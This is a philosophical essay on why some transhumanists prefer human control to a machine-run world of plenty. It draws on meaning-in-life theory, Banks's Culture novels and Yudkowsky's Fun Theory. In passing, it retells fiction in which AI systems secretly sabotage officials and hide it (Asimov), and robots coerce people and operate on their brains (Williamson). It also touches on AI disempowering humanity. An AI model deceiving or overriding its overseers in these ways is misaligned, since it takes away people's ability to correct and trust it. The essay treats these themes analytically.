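# Why some transhumanists prefer human control to a world of plenty run by machines

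## The dispute and the argument behind it

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and fixed intelligence. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Max More repeats his 1990 definition of transhumanism as a class of philosophies of life that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (1999), which drew on the work of More, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and others in the movement, presents this as an extension of the way people already improve themselves through education and culture. They can also use technology to improve themselves, until some observers would no longer call the result human.

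*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) counted artificial intelligence among the future technologies that transhumanism studies. Transhumanists are divided over superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such machines could bring about post-scarcity, an economy that produces most goods in abundance with hardly any human labour, so that everyone can have them for little or nothing. Some things would still be scarce, such as a house on one particular beach.

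In a machine-run society, kind, superintelligent machines make the decisions that shape it and provide its people with plenty, as in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In a human-controlled future, people, enhanced or not, make those decisions. Some transhumanists prefer the human-controlled future even if it is less comfortable, mainly because they think a life has meaning only if people shape their own future by their own efforts.

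These transhumanists want longer lives and better minds, and many of them want very capable machines too. The Alignment Forum's *Transhumanism*, a short reference page on a website for AI safety research, lists AI among the means of enhancement. It refers readers to both Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants people to remain the main characters of the future. The dispute is over who should be in charge once the technology works.

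"Human control" can mean two things here. People much like those alive today might command machines far cleverer than themselves, or people might enhance themselves until they were the machines' equals. Unenhanced people might only be able to approve advice they cannot check. Enhanced people would avoid that problem, but they might change so much that it becomes unclear whose future they had saved. Nyholm and Rüther (2023), in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, describe a possibility in between, in which people treat AI systems as extensions of their own minds and so count the systems' accomplishments as their own.

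*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could destroy or disempower humankind, includes an outcome in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over the direction of civilisation. By its account, they would lose the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have that ability without supervising every action or understanding every component. A parliament could lack it despite having formal authority over the machines, if its votes no longer changed anything. The analysis also separates how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they lose it for good. This distinction is useful because a society could delegate most of its decisions for a century and still be able to take them back.

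### Meaning, happiness and moral worth

Philosophers mostly distinguish meaning from happiness and from goodness, though people generally don't in everyday talk. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) starts from everyday examples, such as visiting her brother in hospital, helping a friend get a sofa down two flights of stairs, and staying up all night to sew her daughter's butterfly costume. She does these things out of love, not because she thinks they are best for her or because duty requires them. People can love philosophy or the cello in much the same way. Wolf argues that being ready to act on such reasons is at the core of our ability to live meaningful lives.

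The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, which Thaddeus Metz published in 2007 and revised in June 2026, adds more grounds for the separation. Van Gogh's life arguably gained meaning when the public took to his paintings after his death, although his well-being could no longer improve. A scientific discovery can add meaning to a life without making the scientist a better person. A life inside Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a device that supplies pleasant illusions, could be happy, but very few philosophers think it could be meaningful.

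Moral standing is also separate from meaning. Someone can believe that some lives have less meaning than others and still believe that everyone counts equally. So a transhumanist who expects lives in a machine-run society to lack meaning can accept that the people there would be cheerful and decent, and that their interests would matter as much as anyone's.

*Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in life*, a survey of the main views, sorts accounts of what gives a life meaning by the role they give to caring. On a purely subjective account, caring about something in a suitable way is enough. On an objective account, a part of someone's life can give it meaning even if she does not care about that part at all. Hybrid accounts make meaning depend on both the caring and the value of what she cares about. In Wolf's influential hybrid account, meaning comes from loving things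 that are worthy of love and actively engaging with them.

The accounts differ on Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones above everything else. The work is still just as pointless, but Taylor, a subjectivist, thought the change turned a wretched existence into a very good one. Wolf disagrees. She can picture the contented Sisyphus only as deluded about the worth of his task or too dulled to notice its futility, and she would not readily call his life meaningful in either case. An objectivist will usually agree with her, because the work produces nothing of value.

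She then supposes that the rolling stone, unknown to Sisyphus, scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. An objectivist who looks only at consequences must now accept that his life has some meaning. Wolf still does not, because Sisyphus doesn't care about the people he protects. Metz, a milder objectivist, thinks caring can add to meaning but is not necessary for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a Mother Teresa who is bored by her charity work. On Metz's view, her life has some meaning but would have more if she took pride in the work.

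Philosophers have not settled whether a meaningful life requires objective value. Evers (2017) argues in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value* that strange cases, such as a man devoted to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, do not show that it does. Some subjectivists accept that, on their view, such a man could have a meaningful life.

The dispute among transhumanists depends a great deal on which account of meaning is right. If subjectivists are right, a resident of a machine-run society who loves her garden has meaning in her life, and only those who want above all to steer history lack it. Wolf holds that a person must also create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise actively affirm something valuable, so looking on with approval is not enough. That rules out a life of pure spectatorship and, she says, a life of smoking pot or doing endless crosswords. But a devoted cellist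 meets her requirement, and a person can honour or affirm something without changing how anything turns out. Her view therefore doesn't fully support the transhumanists who prefer human control. It supports them somewhat, because she suggests that useful activities are, to that extent, better candidates for meaning than useless ones. Other philosophers drop the requirement of activity and argue that being loved, or even mere rest, can be a source of meaning.

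### The meaning objection, step by step

The meaning objection is that human lives in a machine-run society would lack meaning, so a human-controlled future is better.

1. *Meaning premise.* A life has meaning only if the person's own efforts affect how things that matter turn out.
2. *Redundancy premise.* In a machine-run society no human effort has such an effect.
3. So human lives in a machine-run society lack meaning.
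4. *Weight premise.* The loss of meaning outweighs the gains in comfort, health and safety.
5. *Feasibility premise.* People can reach and keep a human-controlled future, and their efforts would count in it.
6. So a human-controlled future is better than a machine-run society.

Step 3 follows from the meaning and redundancy premises if "affect" has the same sense in both, but it is hard to find one sense that makes both premises plausible. Suppose a woman bakes a loaf for a friend when a machine would have delivered a better one. She brought the loaf about, but her friend would have eaten well without her. If affecting something means bringing it about, the redundancy premise is false, since people in a machine-run society could bake, garden and bring up children. If it means making a difference that nobody and nothing else would have made, the redundancy premise becomes much more plausible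 and the meaning premise much less so. Someone who pulls a child from a burning building seems to do something meaningful even if a second rescuer stood ready at the door.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument that doesn't involve machines. If the universe already contains infinite value, the argument goes, nobody can add to the total, so nobody's life has meaning. One reply is that meaning comes from being the source of some value, whether or not the total changes. A defender of machine-run societies can give the same reply about the loaf.

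The argument also has a small gap before step 6. The meaning premise states only a necessary condition, so a life could meet it and still be meaningless for some other reason. The objection must therefore assume that many lives in a human-controlled future would be meaningful, as most philosophers in the field suppose many lives are now, and this seems easy to grant. A larger worry is that most philosophers treat meaning as a matter of degree. Lives in a machine-run society might have less meaning rather than none, in which case the weight premise holds only if a partial loss of meaning outweighs the end of poverty and disease.

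In a closely parallel debate, some philosophers of religion hold that a perfect God would take away the meaning that comes from being one's own boss. T. J. Mawson grants that loss but replies that God would also make greater kinds of meaning available, so people would gain on balance. Someone who accepts only weakened forms of the meaning and redundancy premises could say the same of a benevolent superintelligence, but would have to name the greater meanings it makes possible.

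### What "struggle" and "destiny" can mean

Stated informally, the objection is that people need to struggle with their own destiny. "Struggle" can mean at least three things, which can occur separately.

It may mean facing difficulty, as achievement does. An achievement is a valuable result that a person brings about through their own difficult and competent effort. But a machine-run society could still have difficulty, since the machines could leave mountains for people to climb. Difficulty is also not enough by itself, since the original Sisyphus worked hard and produced nothing of value.

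It may also mean making a difference, which is the sense used in the meaning premise. Some philosophers think that talk about meaning is fundamentally about contribution, while others think it covers a looser cluster of ideas that includes noteworthy impact. A person can make a difference without any difficulty, for instance by pressing a button that keeps a dam from bursting.

Human control may also mean directing one's own life. Nyholm and Rüther imagine a day on which a smart fridge and an app decide someone's breakfast, a self-driving car suggests a stop at the gym, and a language model drafts the affectionate message to their partner. This person still has a job and takes responsibility for what the machines propose, but decides almost nothing. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further, imagining people who let a vastly intelligent machine choose their dinner, vote, partner and work,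 and so become its "happy slaves". It argues that such people would lose any coherent subjective meaning in their lives. This is partly a prediction about psychology, which the scenario alone does not establish. A related worry is domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere in one's choices at will. A person could be dominated in this sense even if the power never interfered and she chose every meal, friend and hobby for herself.

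These readings call for different remedies. Rüther (2025), in *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics*, asks what a good life looks like in a "post-labor, post-decision world", but people could stop working and still make their own decisions. A transhumanist who cares about self-direction might accept a society in which machines do all the work as long as people make the decisions, while one who cares about making a difference might not.

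"Destiny" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the course of one person's life or the course of humanity. Machines could steer civilisation and let each person run her own affairs. Humanity could also govern itself while most individuals had almost no say in the result, which is roughly the situation now. The meaning premise is about individual lives, but the complaint about machine rule is mostly about the species, so the objection needs some link between them. One possible link is that a person's life gains meaning from her part in a humanity that decides its own course. Samuel Scheffler has argued for a related link, claiming that very little meaning would remain in our lives if the human race were soon to die out. But a humanity that machines look after has not died out, so his claim would need a further argument to support this one. Philosophers have hardly explored whether a group can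 have meaning over and above the lives of its members.

### What could count as evidence

The meaning premise is conceptual. Philosophers test it against cases like Sisyphus and against what people already believe about lives they admire. Wolf explicitly starts from common opinions, as Aristotle did. Surveys of what people judge meaningful are therefore somewhat relevant to the premise, though a majority can be wrong. If a subjective account is correct, experiments on what people care about are more directly relevant, because meaning then consists only in caring.

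The redundancy premise is partly conceptual, because of the problem with the word "affect", and partly empirical. Bostrom uses the term "post-instrumental condition" for a state in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. Whether machines could bring that about depends on what they can do and on whether some goods, such as a parent's love, have to come from a particular person. Nyholm and Rüther point out that automation can open a "meaningfulness gap" when machines take over tasks that gave people meaning and nothing comparable replaces them. It can also add meaning when machines remove drudgery and give people time for better things that the machines don't take over. Studies of what people do with freed time can help to show which is more likely.

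The weight premise is a value judgement, but evidence can inform it. Wolf notes that most people will put up with a great deal of stress and anxiety to pursue what they love. This is some evidence that fulfilment matters a lot to them, but it doesn't show that they would accept illness or poverty for it. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), a review of research on whether work gives people meaning, found that the connection is far less clear than people commonly suppose and varies greatly among today's workers and over time. If the same holds for influence over the future, losing that influence would matter a lot to some people and little to others.

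The feasibility premise is mostly empirical. It depends partly on how well people can oversee systems more capable than themselves, whether enhancement could keep pace with machines, and whether institutions that hand over decisions ever get them back. The premise's second half, that people's efforts would count, needs separate evidence. If a handful of people commanded the machines, the future would be under human control, but nearly everyone else would have no more influence than the residents of a machine-run society.

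## Imagined societies run by machines

Novelists described machine-run societies long before anyone could build a capable machine. Their stories can serve as thought experiments. The novelist stipulates how a society works, and readers ask whether they would want to live there and, if not, what is wrong with it. The stories are most useful for testing the meaning premise, which philosophers already test on invented cases, but they aren't evidence of how real machines or people would behave.

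The most detailed example is the Culture, a civilisation that the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote about from 1987 until his death in 2013. Banks did not intend it as a warning. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) reprints a CNN interview in which he called it his "secular heaven" and said he would absolutely live there.

### How the Culture works

*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes an imagined society of about thirty trillion people scattered through the galaxy. Most live on Orbitals, enormous artificial rings that circle stars. Artificial intelligences called Minds, which are far cleverer than any human, run the Orbitals and the starships. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, so nobody has to work and nobody suffers for anyone else's comfort. People have no money and no inherited diseases. They usually live for three and a half to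 four centuries but can choose to live forever, and their glands release mood-altering drugs on command.

It is less clear who governs the Culture. Jacobs places all power with the Minds, and the philosopher Joseph Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, describes a benevolent technocracy that makes every important decision. Banks gives people somewhat more power. Anyone may call a vote on any issue, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. A supervising machine then usually carries out the decision, while people take turns as liaison officers. The Culture has no laws, but rude people stop getting invitations, and a murderer gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

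These votes can matter. When the Culture voted on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire, each ship and habitat voted separately, and the minority declared itself neutral and split off. On a starship, however, Banks says the most arrogant Minds at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour. So machines do not rule the Culture entirely, but the redundancy premise is nearly true of any one citizen, whose vote counts for almost nothing among billions. The same is arguably true of a voter in a large country today.

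People in the Culture fill their time with games, parties, study, travel and art. In a 2010 interview that Roberts (2014) published, Banks said that creativity is very important there, but only at an amateur level. People make things because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better.

Some things are still scarce in the Culture. In *Look to Windward* (2000), anyone could experience the premiere of a composer's new work perfectly in a simulation. Jacobs recounts that people want to attend in person so badly that they trade favours for seats, even agreeing to go camping with people they can't stand. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the champion game-player Gurgeh complains that people in the Culture have nothing to bet with, and later cheats to avoid losing to a girl. Jacobs concludes that there may be no such thing as a society without scarcity. If he is right, people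 in a machine-run society would still have things to strive for and could still fail to get them, but nothing Gurgeh wins at home affects the Culture's direction.

### The urge not to feel useless

An appendix to the first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), names one desire that the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself, "the urge not to feel useless". The Culture's answer is Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations. Contact studies less advanced societies and, when it thinks interference is justified, interferes openly or secretly to make them kinder and freer. Banks says in his essay that people who only enjoyed themselves would find life slightly empty, and that Contact's good works let them feel "vicariously useful".

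Banks agrees with the transhumanists who prefer human control that comfort alone would not satisfy people. His remedy is Contact, but Contact is a very small part of the Culture, and the average citizen rarely meets one of its ships. Most citizens can feel useful only in the way that someone who pays no tax might take pride in her country's foreign aid. Under the meaning premise, a person's own efforts must affect things that matter, so most citizens would fall short however useful they felt. Contact's human agents do better, but the Minds could presumably build machines to do the agents' jobs.

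Banks mentions a second remedy. Some manufacturing and maintenance needs intelligent supervision, and the Culture can adjust the amount of supervision needed to match how much people want to do. This seems a weak form of usefulness, because a supervisor who learned that her post existed because she wanted one might well feel useless again.

Contact's good works can also go badly wrong. It secretly backed a movement against the caste system of a species called the Chelgrians, and billions of Chelgrians died in the civil war that followed. Banks told Roberts that the Culture had got this wrong and would learn to intervene more cautiously. He compared the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor taking a basket of bread to the villagers, but thought even this was better than nothing.

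Heath is more critical, arguing that Contact turns other societies into copies of the Culture and that many citizens have no other source of meaning. Banks denies that Contact makes copies and says it tries to help civilisations develop their own potential. He says the Culture doesn't generally encourage outsiders to join because that looks too much like colonialism, though some individuals and even whole civilisations do. On either account, Contact can make citizens feel useful only while people elsewhere are worse off. If it finished its work, they would have to find another way to feel useful or do without.

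### Horza's complaint and Banks's answer

*Consider Phlebas* follows Horza, a shape-changing spy who fights for the Idirans. He tells a captured Culture agent that the Idirans are on the side of "boring, old-fashioned biological life", however many people they kill, while her people are "ruled by your machines". Karin Kross quotes this speech in Reactor's *The Culture Reread* (2018). Horza also expects the Culture's Minds to notice one day how wasteful their humans are.

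Heath thinks there is more to Horza's complaint than this. In his view, Horza really wants a society that can give people a deeper meaning, and the Culture turns everything into a joke. The speech itself doesn't mention meaning, so this is Heath's interpretation. Heath himself also argues that work gives most people their main sense of meaning and achievement, and that without it everything becomes a hobby. He thinks hobbies can't give a life meaning because they are optional, and nothing would change if a person stopped.

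Heath confuses whether people have to do something with whether it matters to others that they do it. Wolf did not have to sew her daughter a butterfly costume, but her daughter would have noticed if she hadn't. Similarly, nobody in the Culture has to be a good friend or an attentive aunt, but if they stopped, it would make a big difference to the people who love them, even if a Mind kept everyone fed. Heath's argument is stronger against solitary pastimes.

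He also argues that people need constraints to choose. People today decide what to do with their lives partly on the basis of their talents, their sex and the country they were born in. Culture citizens can change their sex, bodies and skills, so they may have no basis for preferring one path to another. This would be a problem even if the machines needed their help. But Banks's citizens usually grow up in large households of aunts, uncles and cousins, and their names record where they were born and the house they were raised in. Those attachments give them some reasons to choose one life over another.

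Horza accepts a great deal of cruelty to keep machines out of power, so he is also an extreme example of the weight premise. The war killed more than 851 billion, and his own side started it as a holy war. Banks told Roberts that he had bent over backwards to present the case against the Culture in this novel, and added "La Culture: c'est moi". Horza could have made his complaint without joining anyone, so a reader may well decide that he picked the wrong allies and still not have answered it.

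Banks's philosophical answer is that "we make our own meanings, whether we like it or not". He thinks the question "What is the meaning of life?" is itself meaningless, because an answer would need a moral framework from outside human life. His view is close to the subjective account of meaning, on which the gardener's love of her garden is enough for meaning.

Banks can believe this and still think people need Contact, if people happen to care about being useful. But usefulness then matters only as long as people want it. If the Minds removed that desire from the next generation, Banks would have little reason to say that anyone had lost anything, whereas the transhumanists who prefer human control would think those people had lost a great deal.

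### Citizens or pets

The description of the Culture's people as pets comes partly from Banks himself. He writes in his essay that starships don't need humans, and that the humans aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Some readers go further and see the Culture as a dystopia whose inhabitants can't recognize it as one. They argue that the Minds keep people as a loving family keeps a dog, giving them every comfort and excellent medical care but almost no control over anything important.

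These readers point out that the citizens' values are surprisingly alike for a population of trillions, and suspect that the Minds arranged this. The novels contain some evidence for this. As Jacobs explains, the Minds invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think, and a drone notices Gurgeh's personality changing when he spends months speaking another language. Some citizens have doubts too. SuperSummary's *Consider Phlebas*, a study guide, quotes Fal 'Ngeestra, a gifted young woman who helps the Culture's war effort, on "the contempt we all guess the Minds must feel for us". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, have also objected to the place of humans in the Culture.

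Other readers reject the comparison with pets. A commenter on the Reactor series called it nonsense because the Minds consistently respect people's autonomy, while many of the societies around them convert people by force or keep slaves. According to Banks, nothing in the Culture is compulsory. People there have freedoms that few owners would give a dog. They can refuse the usual genetic changes, tell the Minds to stop listening, decide when to die, or leave for a civilisation that suits them better. They also have a vote on going to war. They can take real risks too, as Fal does when she falls while climbing a mountain and lies in pain for a day.

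But people who leave the Culture lose its technology, and Contact supervises their arrival and may step in later. Contact will follow someone who takes a private starship to make himself emperor of a backward planet. These limits mostly protect other people, as ordinary laws do, but the Minds enforce them, and nobody could stop the Minds from making them stricter.

The replies are fairly strong against the charge that the Minds run people's private lives, but much weaker against the charge that people are useless. A woman who can climb mountains, refuse help and emigrate may still have nothing to do that anyone needs done. Fal is a rare exception, because the Minds want her advice.

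### What other stories object to

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is mainly about dependence. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music and conversation at the press of a button. They have come to rely on the Machine and even to worship it, though it is not superintelligent. Nobody understands the whole of it any longer. When it develops faults, people complain and then get used to them, and they die when it finally breaks down.

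The story is relevant to the feasibility premise because it shows how people could lose the skills they would need to take back control. It also favours human control under the weight premise, since the comfort weighed against that control might not last. Neither point implies that life under a reliable machine would lack meaning.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive with orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They apply the last order so strictly that they forbid people to drive, use sharp tools or do much else that might hurt them. Anyone who stays unhappy gets brain surgery and is content afterwards. By the end, the main character has nothing to do but sit with his hands folded. People are redundant in this story because the robots forcibly stop them from doing things. The story is therefore a good argument against overprotective machines,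 but a poor one against the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, who let Fal 'Ngeestra climb mountains.

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers plan the world economy, and war and want have almost disappeared. The human official nominally in charge is worried by small, unexplained errors. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the computers are making the errors on purpose so that their opponents lose their positions, and that they hide this because the truth would hurt people. The official protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic forces, the weather and war had always decided what happened.

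Her reply challenges the comparison at the end of the meaning objection, because the realistic alternative to a future that machines control might be one that nobody controls. A transhumanist could answer that people were slowly gaining control over disease, famine and war, and that the computers ended that progress by finishing the job for them. It is still fair to ask how much control people would be giving up.

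In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), human Controllers rather than machines run society. They breed people in bottles for their place in a caste system, train them from infancy to love that place, and give them a pleasant drug to take when they are unhappy. Nearly everyone has a useful job. One Controller explains that the state could easily halve the working day, but that trying this in Ireland led to unrest and heavier drug use.

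The people in Huxley's *Brave New World* are contented and useful, yet most readers are appalled. Readers probably object that someone else decided in advance what these people would want, since uselessness can't be the reason. That objection is awkward for a simple subjective account of meaning, and it is a reason to distrust any plan to cure people of the wish to be useful.

A benevolent superintelligence could meet most of these complaints without giving up power. It could answer Forster by being reliable and teaching people to live without it, Williamson by letting them take risks, Asimov by telling them the truth, and Huxley by leaving their children's desires alone. The meaning objection therefore has to rest on the two complaints that remain, the official's protest about humanity's say in its future and the uselessness that Banks tries to relieve with Contact.

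### How far to trust the stories

Novelists decide how their imagined societies turn out. Huxley made up the unrest in Ireland, and Banks made up thousands of years of mostly contented leisure. They can't both be right about what people do with free time, and neither story is evidence. Banks's claim that people hate to feel useless is more credible, but only because readers recognise it from their own lives. Surveys and experiments can test it better than a novel can.

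Stories also need something to go wrong. *In conversation with David Conyers* quotes Banks as saying that trillions of people having a brilliant time "would be boring to write and read about", so he wrote about the edges of the Culture. He told The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, that "you can't write an interesting novel about a utopia", and he told io9 that he included the wars because he needed tension and conflict. Readers therefore see far more of Contact than an ordinary citizen would. This weakens Jacobs's inference from the novels that a society without internal struggles will always need external ones. He accepts that part of the pattern comes from writing novels, but suggests that people about whom no stories can be told would not be recognisably people. That seems too strong, because two people in a long and happy friendship may give a novelist little to work with and still be recognisably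 people.

In his 1943 essay "Can Socialists Be Happy?", George Orwell argued that writers who describe a perfect society almost never make it sound happy, and he counted H. G. Wells and William Morris among the failures. Dickens does much better with the Cratchits' Christmas dinner, because the family is poor and the dinner will soon be over. Orwell thought people picture happiness mainly by contrast. People are in charge in Morris's utopia and it still sounds dull, so a reader who finds the Culture hollow may be reacting to a description of permanent happiness rather than to the Minds.

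Most of these imagined societies contain another evil besides the loss of human control. Forster's society kills infants who look too strong, Williamson's robots operate on people's brains, Asimov's computers lie, and Huxley's Controllers stunt the lower castes before birth. A reader who recoils from such a society can't easily tell how much of the reaction is to the loss of control. A fair test would remove the other evils.

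Banks's Culture comes closest to a world of plenty run by machines, and readers disagree about it. Banks expected this, writing that its stability might strike us as either extremely peaceful or rather disappointing, depending on our temperament. Everyone who has judged the Culture also grew up in a world where work brings income and respect, which may make a life without work look emptier than it would feel. Someone born in the Culture would not have that bias, but the Minds would have designed her language and looked after her all her life. Her approval would not settle whether the society is good, just as the contentment of Huxley's workers does not settle it for theirs.

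## Yudkowsky's case for people as the main characters

Ten years before Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Banks's Culture, Max More gave transhumanists a reason to refuse a life under benevolent supervision. More was president of the Extropy Institute, whose members, the Extropians, wanted to increase "extropy", roughly a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) made self-direction one of the movement's seven principles. More wrote that Extropians "seek neither to rule nor to be ruled". Self-directed people work out their own values and purposes, decide for themselves how to change, and take responsibility for the results.

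More made two objections that apply to kind rulers as well as cruel ones. He argued that compulsion, even for someone's own protection, weakens the connection between her choices and what happens to her. He also argued that people become passive when they expect progress as a gift from a superior force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials. A benevolent superintelligence would be such a force, although he did not list it as an example.

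More's principles don't include the meaning objection, because he objected mainly to coercion. He accepted restrictive communities as long as people could leave them, so he had little reason to object if people freely handed their affairs to a machine and could take them back. He also argued that no group of experts can understand and control an economy made up of individuals like themselves, but a machine far cleverer than anyone in the economy need not fail for that reason. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) narrowed the ban on coercion to "mature, sound minds" but kept the point about the connection between choice and outcome. A superintelligence that never forced anyone could still cut that connection or make people passive, and Yudkowsky's essays are largely about these two dangers.

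### An extra lion

Yudkowsky worked on AI safety at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 and early 2009 he wrote a series of essays on what he called Fun Theory. He asked what would be worth doing once people could change almost anything about the world and themselves, and whether they would ever run out of such things. He used "fun" to mean whatever makes a life go well, amusing or not. He said he wanted to win back people who had turned away from transhumanism because they couldn't picture a future in which they would be happy.

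In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied Fun Theory to the Culture and found several faults. Its games are very complicated but have no lasting consequences. Anyone who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it instead of telling her to work it out for herself. People don't seem to get any cleverer over their long lives, and then they choose to die. But his main complaint is about the Minds, and he explains it through a children's book.

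In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children arrive in Narnia, a land that the White Witch keeps in permanent winter, and defeat her with the help of Aslan, a talking lion. Yudkowsky points out that it is really Aslan who defeats her. He was already leading an army he had gathered before the children arrived, and he has no obvious need of them. The plot would make more sense if the children had led the armies on their own, but "this story has an extra lion". Yudkowsky thinks the Culture has the same fault, with Minds in place of the lion.

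Yudkowsky says his objection to Banks's Minds doesn't depend on their meddling. He asks readers whether they would prefer a Culture with the same technology, health, wealth and freedom, but without Minds to take over the role of main character. He then imagines a transhumanist protesting that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth. He answers that this transhumanist has admitted the Minds are a necessary evil.

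Comparing the Culture with and without its Minds, all else equal, can show that the Minds are a drawback but not how serious a drawback they are. Someone could prefer the Culture without Minds and still prefer the Culture with Minds to any world that people could run for themselves. To show how much the Minds count against the Culture, Yudkowsky would need to compare it with a world that people could actually run, and he doesn't do that here.

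### Being needed

Yudkowsky says the humans in the Culture need to be needed, but the Minds don't need them. He rejects Banks's answer that the good works of Contact justify the human lives. The Minds could do that work better and faster, so it can hardly be the justification. The work would also end once there was no one left to rescue, and if relieving suffering were all that made life worthwhile, the society would then have no reason to go on. He concludes that either life in the Culture is good enough to need no outside justification, or the Culture ought to change it.

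He is just as dismissive of small roles that the Minds might create to give people meaning, probably because a person in such a role makes no difference. Suppose a Mind lets a man run a harbour but would quietly correct any mistake before a ship came to harm. He may work hard and well, and the crews may thank him, but the ships would arrive safely even if he slept all day. His job would matter if the Mind really left the harbour to him, so that ships sank when he slept, but the Mind would then be letting sailors drown to give him something to do.

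The claim that people need to be needed is weaker than the meaning premise, because Yudkowsky is describing only the emotional make-up of people as they are now, while the meaning premise applies to any life. He would accept the creation of new minds that were happy to live alongside superintelligences. Otherwise, he says, people should keep superintelligences off the "playing field" where human-level minds live. This puts him closer to Banks than their disagreement suggests. His concern is for the six billion people who were alive when he wrote. He refuses to create, on his own authority, a mind that takes away their future, and the title of his essay refers to that loss.

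### Steering, and help that destroys it

In a companion essay, *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky (2009) explains how a helper can take away a person's chance to steer her own future. He says people steer when they push the future towards what they prefer, with at least a rough grasp of how their actions lead to results. Helping someone means pushing her future in roughly the direction she was already pushing it. Human helpers can't predict the future or find every connection between her actions and what happens, so they leave her plenty to do, but a superintelligence might leave her nothing to do.

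Such help can stop a person from steering her own future in either of two ways. It can be so strong that the good outcome no longer depends on her choices, or she can think it so reliable that she no longer feels any pressure to try. Some rich parents remove that pressure from their children's lives. An heir with a hundred million dollars in trust still has things he could do, but he may have no strong motive to do them. Yudkowsky adds that not every such child withers.

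Suppose a woman wants to keep her town's small theatre open for another year, and that it has a 0.2 chance of surviving if she does nothing and a 0.7 chance if she tries. The difference, 0.5, roughly measures how much she influences the outcome.

| Her helper | Chance if she does nothing | Chance if she tries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Secures the theatre either way | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
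| Only prevents her death | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Teaches her to raise money | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The helper who secures the theatre does the most for the town but leaves her with no influence over whether the theatre survives. The one who would only save her life doesn't change her influence, and the one who teaches her increases it. So the objection is not to help itself, or even to powerful helpers.

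The difference measures only the link between choice and outcome. If the helper who protects her life also made her so comfortable that she lost interest in the theatre, the difference would still be 0.5, but she would have stopped using her influence over whether it survives. The measure also depends on how one describes the outcome, because a helper can guarantee that the theatre survives but not that she is the one who saves it. The difference is close to zero for a rescuer who has another ready to step in, though few people would call his rescue pointless.

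Yudkowsky gives an example in which a little help takes away a man's control over how much money he ends up with. An AI aims to ensure that the man has at least $1 million. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250 and leaves. The man earned 99.975 per cent of the money, but Yudkowsky thinks he had no control over the outcome, because if he had been going to idle, the AI would have predicted it and given him the whole million. Yudkowsky thinks a flat million, given whatever the man did, would have helped him more and constrained him less, since every dollar he earned would add to his total, which would come to $1,999,750. But the problem would return if the AI had chosen to give him the million in order to bring him to exactly that total.

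This looks odd, because the man receives the same gift and ends up with the same total, and only the AI's reasoning differs. A commenter suggested that the difference lies in how the AI would have acted if the man had worked more or less. That seems right, and makes the preference less strange. A father who covers whatever rent his son can't pay may give as much this year as a father who gives his son a fixed sum every month, but only the son with the fixed sum gains from each extra hour he works.

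Yudkowsky does not want to steer everything. He writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI cured it. That is a large concession for anyone who uses his argument to support the weight premise, since curing diseases is among the most important things people now achieve.

### Why hiding the help would not work

If people stop trying because they expect help, a helper could pretend that it won't step in and then step in anyway. People tend to catch on, as Yudkowsky thinks they did with Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the American central bank, though a superintelligence might lie more successfully. His main answer is that people care about facts outside their own heads. Someone can want to steer her life, not just believe she does, as she can want the person she loves to be a real person, not a puppet with no inner life. In the theatre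 example, the lie would restore her effort by making her believe in a difference of 0.5, but the true difference would still be 0, so she would have no more influence than before.

The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether this meant that someone could have more fun in one situation than in another with the same brain state. Yudkowsky said yes, because Fun Theory is about what is valuable. If only brain states mattered, he thought, people could just stimulate their brains into pleasure. So he agrees with subjectivists that what is good for a person depends on what she cares about, but he thinks she can fail to get it without noticing. For example, a woman who wants to steer and wrongly believes that she does is missing something, even if she is content.

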